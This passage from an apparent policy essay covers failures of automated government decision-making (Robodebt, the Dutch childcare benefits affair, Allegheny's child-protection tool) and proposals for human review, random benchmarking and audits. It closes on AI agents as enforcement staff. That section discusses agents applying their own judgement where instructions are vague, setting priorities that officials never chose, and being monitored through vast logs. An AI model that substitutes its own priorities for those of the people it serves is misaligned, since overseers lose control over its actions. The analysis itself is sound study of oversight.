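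Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had reason to expect that most would not respond. By January 27, 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" at this stage, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

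The law still required the department to establish that a person had been overpaid. In practice, it treated an average as proof unless the recipient could disprove it. An officer reading the file of the woman in the example might have noticed that she first claimed benefits just after her job ended, but under Robodebt she had to find the payslips herself.

The department could also collect the money without a court order. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, told reporters that Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017 without warning, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that this left her unable to pay for her daughter's medical care.

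### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison, who later became prime minister, agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the legal changes. Less than two weeks later, a draft proposal to Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely said that the department's way of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on March 25.

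By January 2017 the press was reporting many plainly wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had opened an inquiry. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The opinion cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules matched the law, and ministers cited the report as proof of this for the next two years. By accepting the agency's account, the Ombudsman helped to keep the scheme going.

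Recipients could ask a tribunal to review the debt, a right American taxpayers lack when the IRS selects them for an audit. Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In those cases, the department recalculated the recipient's debt from other evidence, but it neither appealed nor stopped averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them, and the department could lose repeatedly without having to change the system.

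The department tried the same approach in the Federal Court when a recipient sued in 2019, recalculating her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. An outside law firm had advised in a 2018 draft that averaging was not permissible, and the department never asked for a final version. But it did consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the department settled a second case and accepted a court declaration to the same effect.

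The Royal Commission criticised several ministers. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled. It said that Christian Porter, one of his successors at Social Services, should at least have asked for any legal advice his department held, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. It also found that Stuart Robert, a later minister, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right". Robert told reporters he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme, according to the Goulburn Post.

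### Refunds, settlements and two findings of corruption

The government announced in 2020 that it would repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel another A$1.751 billion in debts. InQld's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023) reports that the government expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

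Refunds did not compensate people for distress. A first class action settled for A$112 million, which included legal costs and which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission made much more evidence public. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, and the Federal Court approved the deal on June 23, 2026. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people had registered for a share, which works out to an average of A$3,800 each.

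In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in 2024 to take no action. The anti-corruption commission's inspector then found that its commissioner had mismanaged a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an independent former judge decided that the cases should be investigated.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two retired officials. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, deliberately misled Social Services staff in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators referred neither for prosecution because they lacked enough admissible evidence, and criminal courts could not hear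 key admissions the two had made during the investigation. The Commission got a fuller explanation than a criminal trial might have produced, but prosecutors could not have used much of it to convict them.

The investigation cleared Morrison and the other three. Morrison had taken 51 proposals from his own portfolio to a committee that met for hours at a time over several weeks. Ministers relied on short summaries from the finance department, and the head of Social Services had approved the statement that no legislation was needed. Given that workload, the investigators thought it unlikely that Morrison had noticed the contradiction with the February memo.

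The two inquiries also disagreed about what the officials had believed. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the legal problem had gone away. The anti-corruption investigators, who heard more than 40 witnesses, concluded that some officials had honestly come to see averaging as a continuation of the old practice. They accepted that there had been serious maladministration, but said this is not necessarily corruption.

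The Royal Commission's findings also led to disciplinary cases. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that 16 people were referred to the Australian Public Service Commission. The Public Service Commission announced in 2024 that 12 of them had breached the public service code of conduct. Only those still in government jobs faced penalties, such as fines and demotions. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law so that former officials and agency heads could face a formal disciplinary finding.

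### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of registered childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on what the parents expect to earn and spend, and adjusts the amount later, so even careful parents can end up owing money. In 2013 the Dutch media exposed a fraud in which Bulgarian gangs had claimed benefits for people who barely lived in the Netherlands, and politicians demanded tougher enforcement.

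The Dutch tax authority chose which applications to check using a risk-classification model, which was separate from the SyRI system that a court stopped in 2020. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It then scored current applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these officials received no explanation of why the model had flagged a family.

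From March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was discriminatory. Foreign parents needed lawful residence to qualify, but the tax authority could have checked that without treating citizenship as a sign of risk. Staff also used nationality when searching for organised fraud, which the regulator called discriminatory too.

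Some of the best-known victims came under suspicion without the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because it suspected the Eindhoven childminding agency they all used. The National Ombudsman criticised this in 2017 and called for compensation.

Selection for a check could ruin a family because the tax authority held that parents who had not paid their full share of childcare costs, or could not prove that they had, had no right to any benefit for that year. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parents pay only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, so the provider receives €11,500. A proportional rule would reduce the benefit to €10,000 × 11,500 / 12,000, or about €9,583, and the parents would repay €417. Under the tax authority's rule, they had to repay the whole €10,000.

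People applied this rule, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it reversed itself and held that the law allowed a proportional calculation.

### Resignation, fines and compensation

The parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), published in December 2020, found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and tax officials, as well as the administrative courts and parliament, which had passed a law that left little room for individual circumstances. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. His party won the election, and he led the next government.

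The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 for keeping an unlawful blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines moved money from one part of the state to another. Public prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority's conduct.

About 69,500 parents had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to the government publication site Officiële bekendmakingen. Officials had completed nearly all the main assessments by the end of 2025. The finance ministry told the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that about 60% of recognised victims received the minimum of €30,000 and that the average was about €40,400. The total came to more than €1.7 billion.

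Many families are still waiting for payment for further losses. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), the foundation that handles most of these claims was completing about 300 a month in September 2026, but needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti told parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026) that a court in The Hague had also held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, in a ruling published in November 2026.

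The compensation scheme also has a crude threshold, since anyone officials recognise as a victim gets at least €30,000, however small the loss. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. That could be almost half of all recognised victims, since the total and average payments suggest there are about 42,000. Senior officials and politicians had reportedly ignored internal warnings, and the mistakes delayed help for people who had suffered real injustice.

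### What the software caused

Some of Robodebt's errors were ordinary software faults. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same job twice if the employer's name appeared in two different versions. Managers had launched it nationally without properly evaluating the trials.

But people had decided to use averaging, and it did not need a computer. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme in which staff raised debts from the same tax data when recipients failed to respond. Later, when the online system proved unworkable, the department brought in many temporary workers and continued averaging. Adding people did not make the debts lawful, because the staff were following the same rule. The software mainly contributed scale and the promise of a saving large enough to interest Cabinet.

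In the Netherlands, the model influenced which families came under suspicion, and did so in a discriminatory way, but it did not determine how much they had to repay. Picking applications at random would have been fairer to foreign parents, but any family picked could still have lost a year's benefit over a few hundred euros. A proportional repayment rule would have prevented much of the financial ruin, even with the biased model in use. The citizenship indicator also cannot explain the Eindhoven case, because it entered the model two years after the fraud team stopped benefits there.

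Managers in both countries received written warnings from their own staff. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority and now the state secretary in charge of the compensation, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted reprehensibly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors disregarded the memo, and the public did not learn of it until 2020.

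### Was nobody responsible?

Calo and Citron base part of their case against automation on officials who could not explain their own systems. Robodebt's arithmetic, by contrast, was simple enough for anyone to follow, and several lawyers followed it. Officials kept the scheme going by leaving averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, misleading the Ombudsman and ignoring the tribunal. The Royal Commission could reconstruct most of this because the government had to produce more than 958,000 documents, and the Commission assigned specific failures to named people.

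The written rule also made Robodebt easier to undo. The department had applied the same unlawful method to everyone, so once the government accepted that the method was wrong, it could search its records for averaged debts and refund them. The Dutch parents were harmed by many separate decisions about missing receipts, unpaid contributions and suspected fraud, so their government has had to assess tens of thousands of families individually, and may have misjudged many of them. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Dutch scheme compensates for much more than the money the state took, and Australians waited until 2026 for the larger settlement. Still, the two cases are some evidence that an error in a written rule is easier to correct than equally harmful errors spread across many officials' decisions.

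Automation does not seem to be the main reason so few individuals faced serious consequences either. In Australia, two departments, a Cabinet committee and a succession of ministers shared responsibility, and several of the people involved had retired by the time investigators finished. In the Netherlands, the committee blamed almost every branch of the state, which was probably accurate but left no obvious person to punish. Bovens described this "problem of many hands" in organisations generally, and most of the people involved in the Dutch case were applying the law without a computer's help.

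The more serious failure of accountability was the delay in ending Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Publication in 2015 might well have stopped Robodebt before it began. But newspapers had explained what was wrong with averaging by January 2017, and the government kept using it for almost three more years. The government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 recommendations counted in iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons for such schemes.

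## Human review, random comparison cases and outside audits

At its height, Robodebt raised debts that no official had checked. Many governments try to prevent this by requiring a person to review a model's recommendations. The requirement helps only if officials can tell when the model is wrong. Some of the best evidence on whether they can comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

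### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

The hotline takes reports of suspected abuse and neglect. State law requires the county to investigate some of them, and staff decide whether to investigate the rest. As with tax audits, the county cannot investigate everyone, and an investigation burdens even the families it clears.

Since August 2016, staff have consulted the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that uses county records to predict how likely a court is to remove a child from home. Its first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. Staff normally see one score from 1 to 20 for each report, which is the score of the child at highest risk. In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", though staff could close the report without one if a supervisor approved.

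For more than a year, a fault in the tool's database queries wrongly set some facts about families to zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as an accidental experiment. Using data on 11,802 reports, they compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the tool should have shown.

Staff investigated 66% of the reports the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

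The staff's suspicions were often right. When caseworkers investigated the underscored reports in that range, they opened a case for more than half of the families, compared with 15% for the other reports. The caseworkers were not simply following the tool, because they never see the score, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

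The hotline staff did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after they started using it, but the share they investigated among reports that warranted the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

The displayed scores were usually close to the correct ones, so the study covers fairly few large scoring errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that these staff did well because they could look up the original records, had heard what the caller said, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who learn the job with the tool already in place might check its scores less carefully.

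Allegheny's staff also look at every report, including those with low scores, whereas officials in many enforcement agencies see only the cases that a model has selected. A tax examiner can drop a return that the model ranked too high but will never open one that it wrongly ranked near the bottom, and mistakenly low scores were the errors that Allegheny's staff caught best.

### Racial gaps with and without the staff

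A second study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared county staff's decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy based on the score alone, in which every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. That policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9 points under the staff's decisions.

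The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the analysis. The table gives their corrected results.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

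Relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of more children of both races, which can widen a gap measured in percentage points. But the proportional gap was larger too, because Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated using the score alone, compared with 16% under the staff's decisions. The cut-off of 15 produces one of the widest gaps of any the researchers tried, but the staff's gap was smaller than the score's at every cut-off.

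Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors. They concluded that staff had narrowed the gap by weighing everything they knew about a family and allowing for the tool's weaknesses.

A narrower gap would be a poor result if staff achieved it by overlooking children in danger, and the evidence on whether they did is weak. In the original data, the score alone was right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for staff. In the corrected data, staff were right 50.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the score, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure because an investigation changes what happens next. For example, a court is less likely to remove a child whose family the county never visits.

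The county says it never uses the tool to decide by itself, so a more practical test is whether staff made better decisions with the tool than before. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and estimated that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11 points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Most of the change came from the highest-risk reports, for which the tool recommends an investigation by default.

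Two of the three authors helped develop the tool. Their estimate assumes that the gap in investigations would have stayed about the same without it, which is consistent with the trends before 2016. Their estimate is also larger than the table's drop from 7.8 to 7.1 points, but the table counts children instead of reports and covers a much shorter period. If both studies are roughly right, the tool made staff somewhat more even-handed, but the gap would have been much wider if the score had been used without them.

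### How human review can protect the agency

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that results like Allegheny's are unusual. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made only by a machine, others give an official the final say, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight without defining the term.

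Most of the research that Green reviews found that people oversee algorithms badly. They tend to defer to a computer even when other evidence contradicts it, and training does not reliably prevent this. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations can make this worse by persuading people to trust a wrong recommendation.

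Officials who override a model often make the decision worse. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. ICE supervisors in New York overrode their tool most often to detain low-risk people.

Green's second objection, about accountability, is that a promise of human review can persuade lawmakers and courts to accept a tool they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and in those cases the judge's ability to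 ignore it is not a sufficient safeguard.

Human review can also shift blame from an agency's leaders to the officials below them. The leaders choose the model, its objective and how many minutes an official gets for each file. If the official then approves a bad recommendation, the leaders can point out that a person made the final decision. This makes Bovens's problem of many hands worse, because the official is an obvious person for the forum to blame but had little control over the system.

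Green would require agencies to justify a high-stakes tool in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need approval to proceed. Allegheny County could now provide some of that evidence, but researchers gathered it only after the county started using its tool. Even good reviewers cannot fix a bad rule such as Robodebt's income averaging.

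### Deciding some cases without the model

Prospective benchmarking, the proposal by Engstrom and Ho, would give an agency a continuing supply of evidence about its model. The agency would:

1. pick some incoming cases at random;
2. hide the model's output from the officials who handle them;
3. compare the results with those of cases in which officials used the model;
4. correct the model, or stop using it, if it does worse.

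Suppose a labour inspectorate receives 10,000 complaints about employers. It picks 500 at random, and inspectors fully investigate them without seeing the model's scores. They find violations in 225, or 45%. A different random 500 would have given a slightly different figure, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 500) ≈ 0.044

or about 4.4 percentage points either way. The true rate among all 10,000 complaints is therefore probably between 41% and 49%. If the model would have flagged 57% of all the employers, the inspectorate could be fairly sure that it flags too many.

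Suppose 50 of the 500 complaints concern businesses run by recent immigrants, and the violation rate among them is also 45%. With 50 in place of 500 in the formula, the margin of error grows to about 14 points, so the group's true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 59%. If the model flagged 57% of the group, the inspectorate could not tell from the sample whether the model was treating them unfairly.

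The inspectorate could reduce the margin of error for this group to 4.4 percentage points by investigating 500 of the group's complaints. But if the group accounts for 1,000 of the 10,000 complaints, that would mean investigating half of the group's complaints. The inspectorate could instead combine samples from ten similar batches, although the model might change in the meantime.

Small groups cause the same difficulty in real experiments. In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment by the economists Grimon and Mills, an agency randomized child-protection workers' access to a risk score. Access reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. But Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that Black children made up only 4% of the children involved with the agency.

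Full investigations are expensive. If each took ten hours, the sample of 500 would take 5,000 hours, or about three inspectors for a year. An agency could save money by letting officials handle the sampled cases as they normally would, without the score. It would then learn whether officials' decisions differ from those based on the score, but not which violations both approaches miss.

The investigations also burden the people in the sample. In the example, 275 employers would go through a full investigation that found nothing, and the inspectorate might otherwise have closed many of those complaints quickly. Random selection at least spreads the burden without regard to who they are. Investigating families at random would be much harder to justify, so child-protection agencies would do better to withhold the score, as in the Grimon and Mills experiment.

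Officials can also distort the comparison. Engstrom and Ho warn that people who have worked with a model may learn to look only for the problems it flags, and so agree with it even when both are wrong. Officials who fear for their jobs might work unusually hard on the sampled cases, while those who like the model might copy what they expect it to do. Having experienced staff work in teams would reduce these risks. Working on the samples would also keep staff in practice, a benefit the IRS gave up when it moved its human classifiers to audits.

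The agency's own incentives may be a bigger obstacle. Engstrom and Ho think agencies have little reason to look for failures in systems they want to present as successes. They suggest that Congress or the President could require benchmarking, or courts could treat decisions made with an untested model as arbitrary. The last option would do little to check agencies' choices of whom to pursue, because under *Chaney* courts usually can't review those choices.

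### Records from the first idea to the last audit

A random comparison can reveal that a model performs badly, but investigators also need to know why, and whose decisions led to it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose that organisations keep records for this purpose throughout a system's life. They call a system with such records "reviewable", a different sense from the one in American law, where the word refers to whether a court may hear a case.

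The idea comes from English administrative law, where judges mostly ask whether an official reached a decision properly, not whether it was the right one. For example, the official must consider the relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones. A judge could apply that test to a model by examining which data its builders chose, without having to understand how it calculates a score.

Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages:

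- **Commissioning:** why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it expected and what it agreed with suppliers.
- **Model building:** where the data came from, and how the builders prepared them and tested the model.
- **Decision-making:** how staff use the system and what happens to people as a result.
- **Investigation:** what audits found and what the organisation disclosed.

Much research on accountable AI focuses on explaining how a model reached its answer, but the fault may not be in the model. In the Robodebt case, for example, the most important records came from the commissioning stage.

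Organisations sometimes fail to keep such records because nobody realises an investigator will need them. Missing records hampered the inspectors who looked for evidence that the IRS had tested its data. But Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything, because this can invade people's privacy and make the useful facts hard to find. They recommend that an organisation work out in advance who is likely to question it, and keep the records those people would need in a form they can understand.

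Records do not guarantee that anyone will act on them. Better records would probably have shortened the Royal Commission's work on Robodebt, but they would not have stopped the scheme unless someone outside the two departments responsible had the right to see them while it was running.

### A dossier, a trigger and an audit

Caputo would legally require American agencies to keep records of this kind. Each important system would have a dossier covering its purpose, its data, its error rates for different groups and the ways testers had tried to make it fail. The dossier would also record which officials can authorise changes, what changes have been made and whether human reviewers ever use their discretion. It would become part of the official record that a court examines, and people could challenge a decision because the dossier was inadequate.

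The agency would have to revise the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effect whenever an update materially changed the results, the factors behind them or the people they affect. This would be less work than a full round of public comment, so agencies could still make minor improvements quickly.

Such a trigger would probably have applied in June 2017, when ICE removed "release" from its detention tool, and the public might have learned of the edit immediately instead of a year later. It would not have applied when the SEC dropped its crypto cases, because no model changed. An agency might also evade the trigger. If the threshold were a five-point change in results, an agency could make three four-point updates without announcing them, unless it had to measure from the last version it had disclosed.

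Caputo proposes "deference to audit" to reward agencies that comply. A judge would ask whether the agency had tested and monitored its system to a set standard, and whether an independent auditor had confirmed this. If so, the judge would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors had missed.

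This reward would matter much less in enforcement. Caputo designed the dossier for making rules and deciding individual claims, such as applications for disability benefits, where people can usually go to court. An agency gains little from a promise of deference if it expects no judge to examine its choice of targets. Congress would probably have to require agencies to prepare the dossier for selection models and give inspectors general or its own auditors the right to see it.

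An agency's own auditors may share its blind spots, so Caputo would add audits by GAO, inspectors general and a central reviewer, perhaps in the White House budget office. GAO and the inspectors general would need more technical staff. A reviewer in the White House would answer to the President, whose priorities the model may implement.

Auditors can also approve a system that pursues the wrong goal if they rely on the agency's own measure of success, as IRS managers did in their yearly reviews of EITC audit selection. To reduce this risk, Caputo would require agencies to state the value judgements in their models, such as which errors they are willing to tolerate. Critics could then dispute those judgements, but an auditor who checked only that the statement existed would not establish whether the goal was right.

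Caputo takes seriously the objection that these measures would burden agencies with more procedure, but replies that auditors can reuse a good test across many systems and millions of decisions, so oversight should cost less per decision. Caputo accepts that if audit costs rise in step with model complexity, the dossier would be one more layer of paperwork and the proposal would have failed.

### The rules in force

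In December 2024, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted Recommendation 2024-5, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement*. ACUS asks agencies to assess a tool's risks, train the staff who rely on it, consult the people it affects and give them a way to complain. It also asks agencies to list on their websites the tools they meaningfully use to find violations, and to describe the data behind those tools.

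Under the ACUS recommendation, an agency that notifies someone of an action such as an audit should disclose whether an algorithmic tool "provided a meaningful basis" for it. People whose complaints a model ranked too low to investigate would get no such notice. The recommendation is only advice, and its disclosure provisions are subject to existing law, which for the IRS includes the statute that protects its selection methods.

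In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which tells federal agencies to adopt AI faster but sets minimum requirements for "high-impact" systems. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum requires agencies to test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it afterwards, train its users, provide human oversight and offer the people affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to document that they were doing this. They are supposed to stop using a system that doesn't meet the requirements, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

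Neither document requires agencies to set aside random cases for officials to decide without the model. An agency could therefore test its system, find that it performs acceptably, and still not know whether its officials would have done better.

By April 2026 the federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, according to Caputo, and agencies had classed 445 of them (about 12%) as high-impact. Those figures do not include how many of the 445 met the minimum duties. The SEC had no process for checking compliance in September 2025, and a year later the IRS was still promising to finish its impact assessments by November 2026.

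Caputo wants to put such requirements into administrative law partly so that courts can enforce them. For now, an agency that neglects its duties under the memorandum answers mainly to the White House, which has also told agencies to adopt AI faster.

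## AI agents as enforcement staff

Most enforcement systems that agencies have described so far produce only a score or a recommendation. An AI agent can do more because it uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. It could open a file, search other records, weigh the evidence, draft a notice and, if the agency allows it, send it.

### Where an agent's discretion lies

A scoring model turns a fixed set of facts about a case into a number and cannot use any others. An agent reads text and can respond to anything in it. Suppose a waiter complains to a labour inspectorate about unpaid overtime and mentions that the manager locks the fire exit at night. A model that ranks complaints by the money owed would not take the locked exit into account. An agent could notice it, look up earlier inspections of the restaurant and refer the case to the fire service. In this respect,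 an agent works more like the King County inspector who knew to look inside meat slicers than like the IRS's DIF score.

Agency staff direct an agent with instructions written in ordinary language, and these are often vague. The company that developed the model has also trained it to behave in certain ways and to prioritize some people's instructions over others'. The agent uses its own judgement where the instructions and training leave a question open.

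OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2026 version, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If a contractor built an inspection agent on an OpenAI model, the contractor would be the developer and the inspectors would be the users. The agent's priorities could then come from the agency, the contractor or OpenAI, so an outsider would have more organisations to question than if the agency used its own scoring model.

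OpenAI also wants its models to use judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model will fail in cases its users did not fully anticipate if it follows instructions only literally. Such cases are common in enforcement, so an agency that buys a capable agent relies partly on the developer's idea of good judgement.

The use of AI agents weakens one legal argument for reviewing automated choices. Engstrom and Ho thought a court might be able to examine a scoring model because its builders have to specify an objective function, the formula the model is built to optimize. An agency that uses agents can instead instruct them as it would human staff, for example to "focus on the worst offenders". The agent will usually write down reasons for each case, which officials often don't, but a judge would still lack a formula to compare with the statute.

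### What agencies have announced

Official accounts of agents doing enforcement work are still rare. The Food and Drug Administration, the agency that won *Chaney*, has published two of the clearer ones. In June 2025 it announced Elsa, a language model for its employees, and said it was already using the tool to identify high-priority inspection targets. Its December 2025 press release, *FDA Expands Artificial Intelligence Capabilities with Agentic AI Deployment*, announced that all employees would have access to agents for multi-step tasks, including inspection and compliance work. Use was optional, and the FDA said the systems included human oversight.

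Neither announcement explained what makes a target high-priority or what an agent may do without asking. If an inspector asks Elsa for a list of factories to visit and then visits them, the model has strongly influenced enforcement even though a person made every decision.

Other agencies' plans, including the IRS leadership's wish for an "AI-first" agency, are less clear. The 3,611 federal uses that Caputo cites include every kind of AI, so it is unclear from the total how many are agents.

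Agents could eventually hold much more power. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) imagine government agents that can initiate subpoenas, warrants, indictments and civil suits, read tax records, decide who gets benefits and give orders to police officers. They assume these agents are as competent as human experts. In early 2025 they considered existing agents brittle and unreliable, but agents have improved a great deal since then.

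### One instruction and a thousand readers

Suppose the head of a labour inspectorate gives the instruction "prioritise serious cases" to a thousand officials, and the head of another inspectorate gives it to a thousand copies of one agent. Both inspectorates receive these complaints:

- A bakery has removed the guard from a dough mixer, but nobody has lost a finger yet.
- A cleaning company has underpaid 400 people by $50 each.
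- A farm owes one worker $15,000 and is holding his passport.

The officials would disagree about the order, with some putting physical danger first and others looking at the number of victims or the sum owed to each. The copies of the agent would agree much more often because they share the same training. They would still differ sometimes, since language models usually choose their words with some randomness and can react to small differences in a file's wording. But if the agent tends to put physical danger first, inspectors across the country will go to bakeries rather than to underpaid cleaners. This might be a reasonable priority, but the head of the inspectorate never chose it and may not notice it until somebody counts the cases.

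A well-designed agent might ask what "serious" means. According to Mowshowitz, the Model Spec tells OpenAI's models to seek clarification when they need it. The head would then have to write a definition, and every copy of the agent could use it. Human officials can ask too, but they may get different answers from different managers, and some will decide for themselves.

The agents would also leave a much fuller log, because software can save every document they open, every search they run and every draft they write. Reading it all would be difficult. If 1,000 copies each handle 50 files a day and write 2,000 words about each file, the inspectorate produces 100 million words a day. An inspector general could read a random sample or search the log with another AI system, but would need some reason to trust that system.

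Mistakes are where the two inspectorates differ most. Suppose any reader has a 10% chance of misunderstanding the instruction, for example by thinking that a case is serious only if someone has already suffered an injury. Let n be the number of readers, p the chance that any one of them gets it wrong, and ρ the correlation between two readers' mistakes. The average number of readers who get it wrong is np, and the variance is

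n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically falls from its average, is the square root of this. For a thousand readers, it depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation between readers' mistakes | Average number who misunderstand | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent officials) | 100 | 9 |
| 0.05 (officials who share some training and managers) | 100 | 68 |
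| 1 (identical copies of one agent) | 100 | 300 |

With independent officials, about a hundred will almost certainly misunderstand, and their colleagues can notice that they are closing unusual cases. With identical agents, there is a 90% chance all of them understand and a 10% chance none do. The average harm is the same, but the inspectorate using agents occasionally fails everywhere at once, and no copy reaches a different answer that could alert someone to the error. Real officials are not fully independent either, as the Cincinnati unit's shared list showed.

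Correcting the mistake is easier with agents, because the agency head can add a sentence to the instruction and every copy will follow it from the next file onwards. But a bad instruction spreads just as fast. ICE had to update its software to remove the "release" recommendation from its detention tool, while an agent's owner might get the same result by typing "normally recommend detention". The developer can also change the agent's behaviour by replacing the underlying model, even if nobody at the agency changes the instruction.

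Now suppose that the instruction is plainly unlawful, such as an order to close every complaint against companies that donated to the minister. If each official independently has only a 0.5% chance of objecting or telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^1000 ≈ 99.3%

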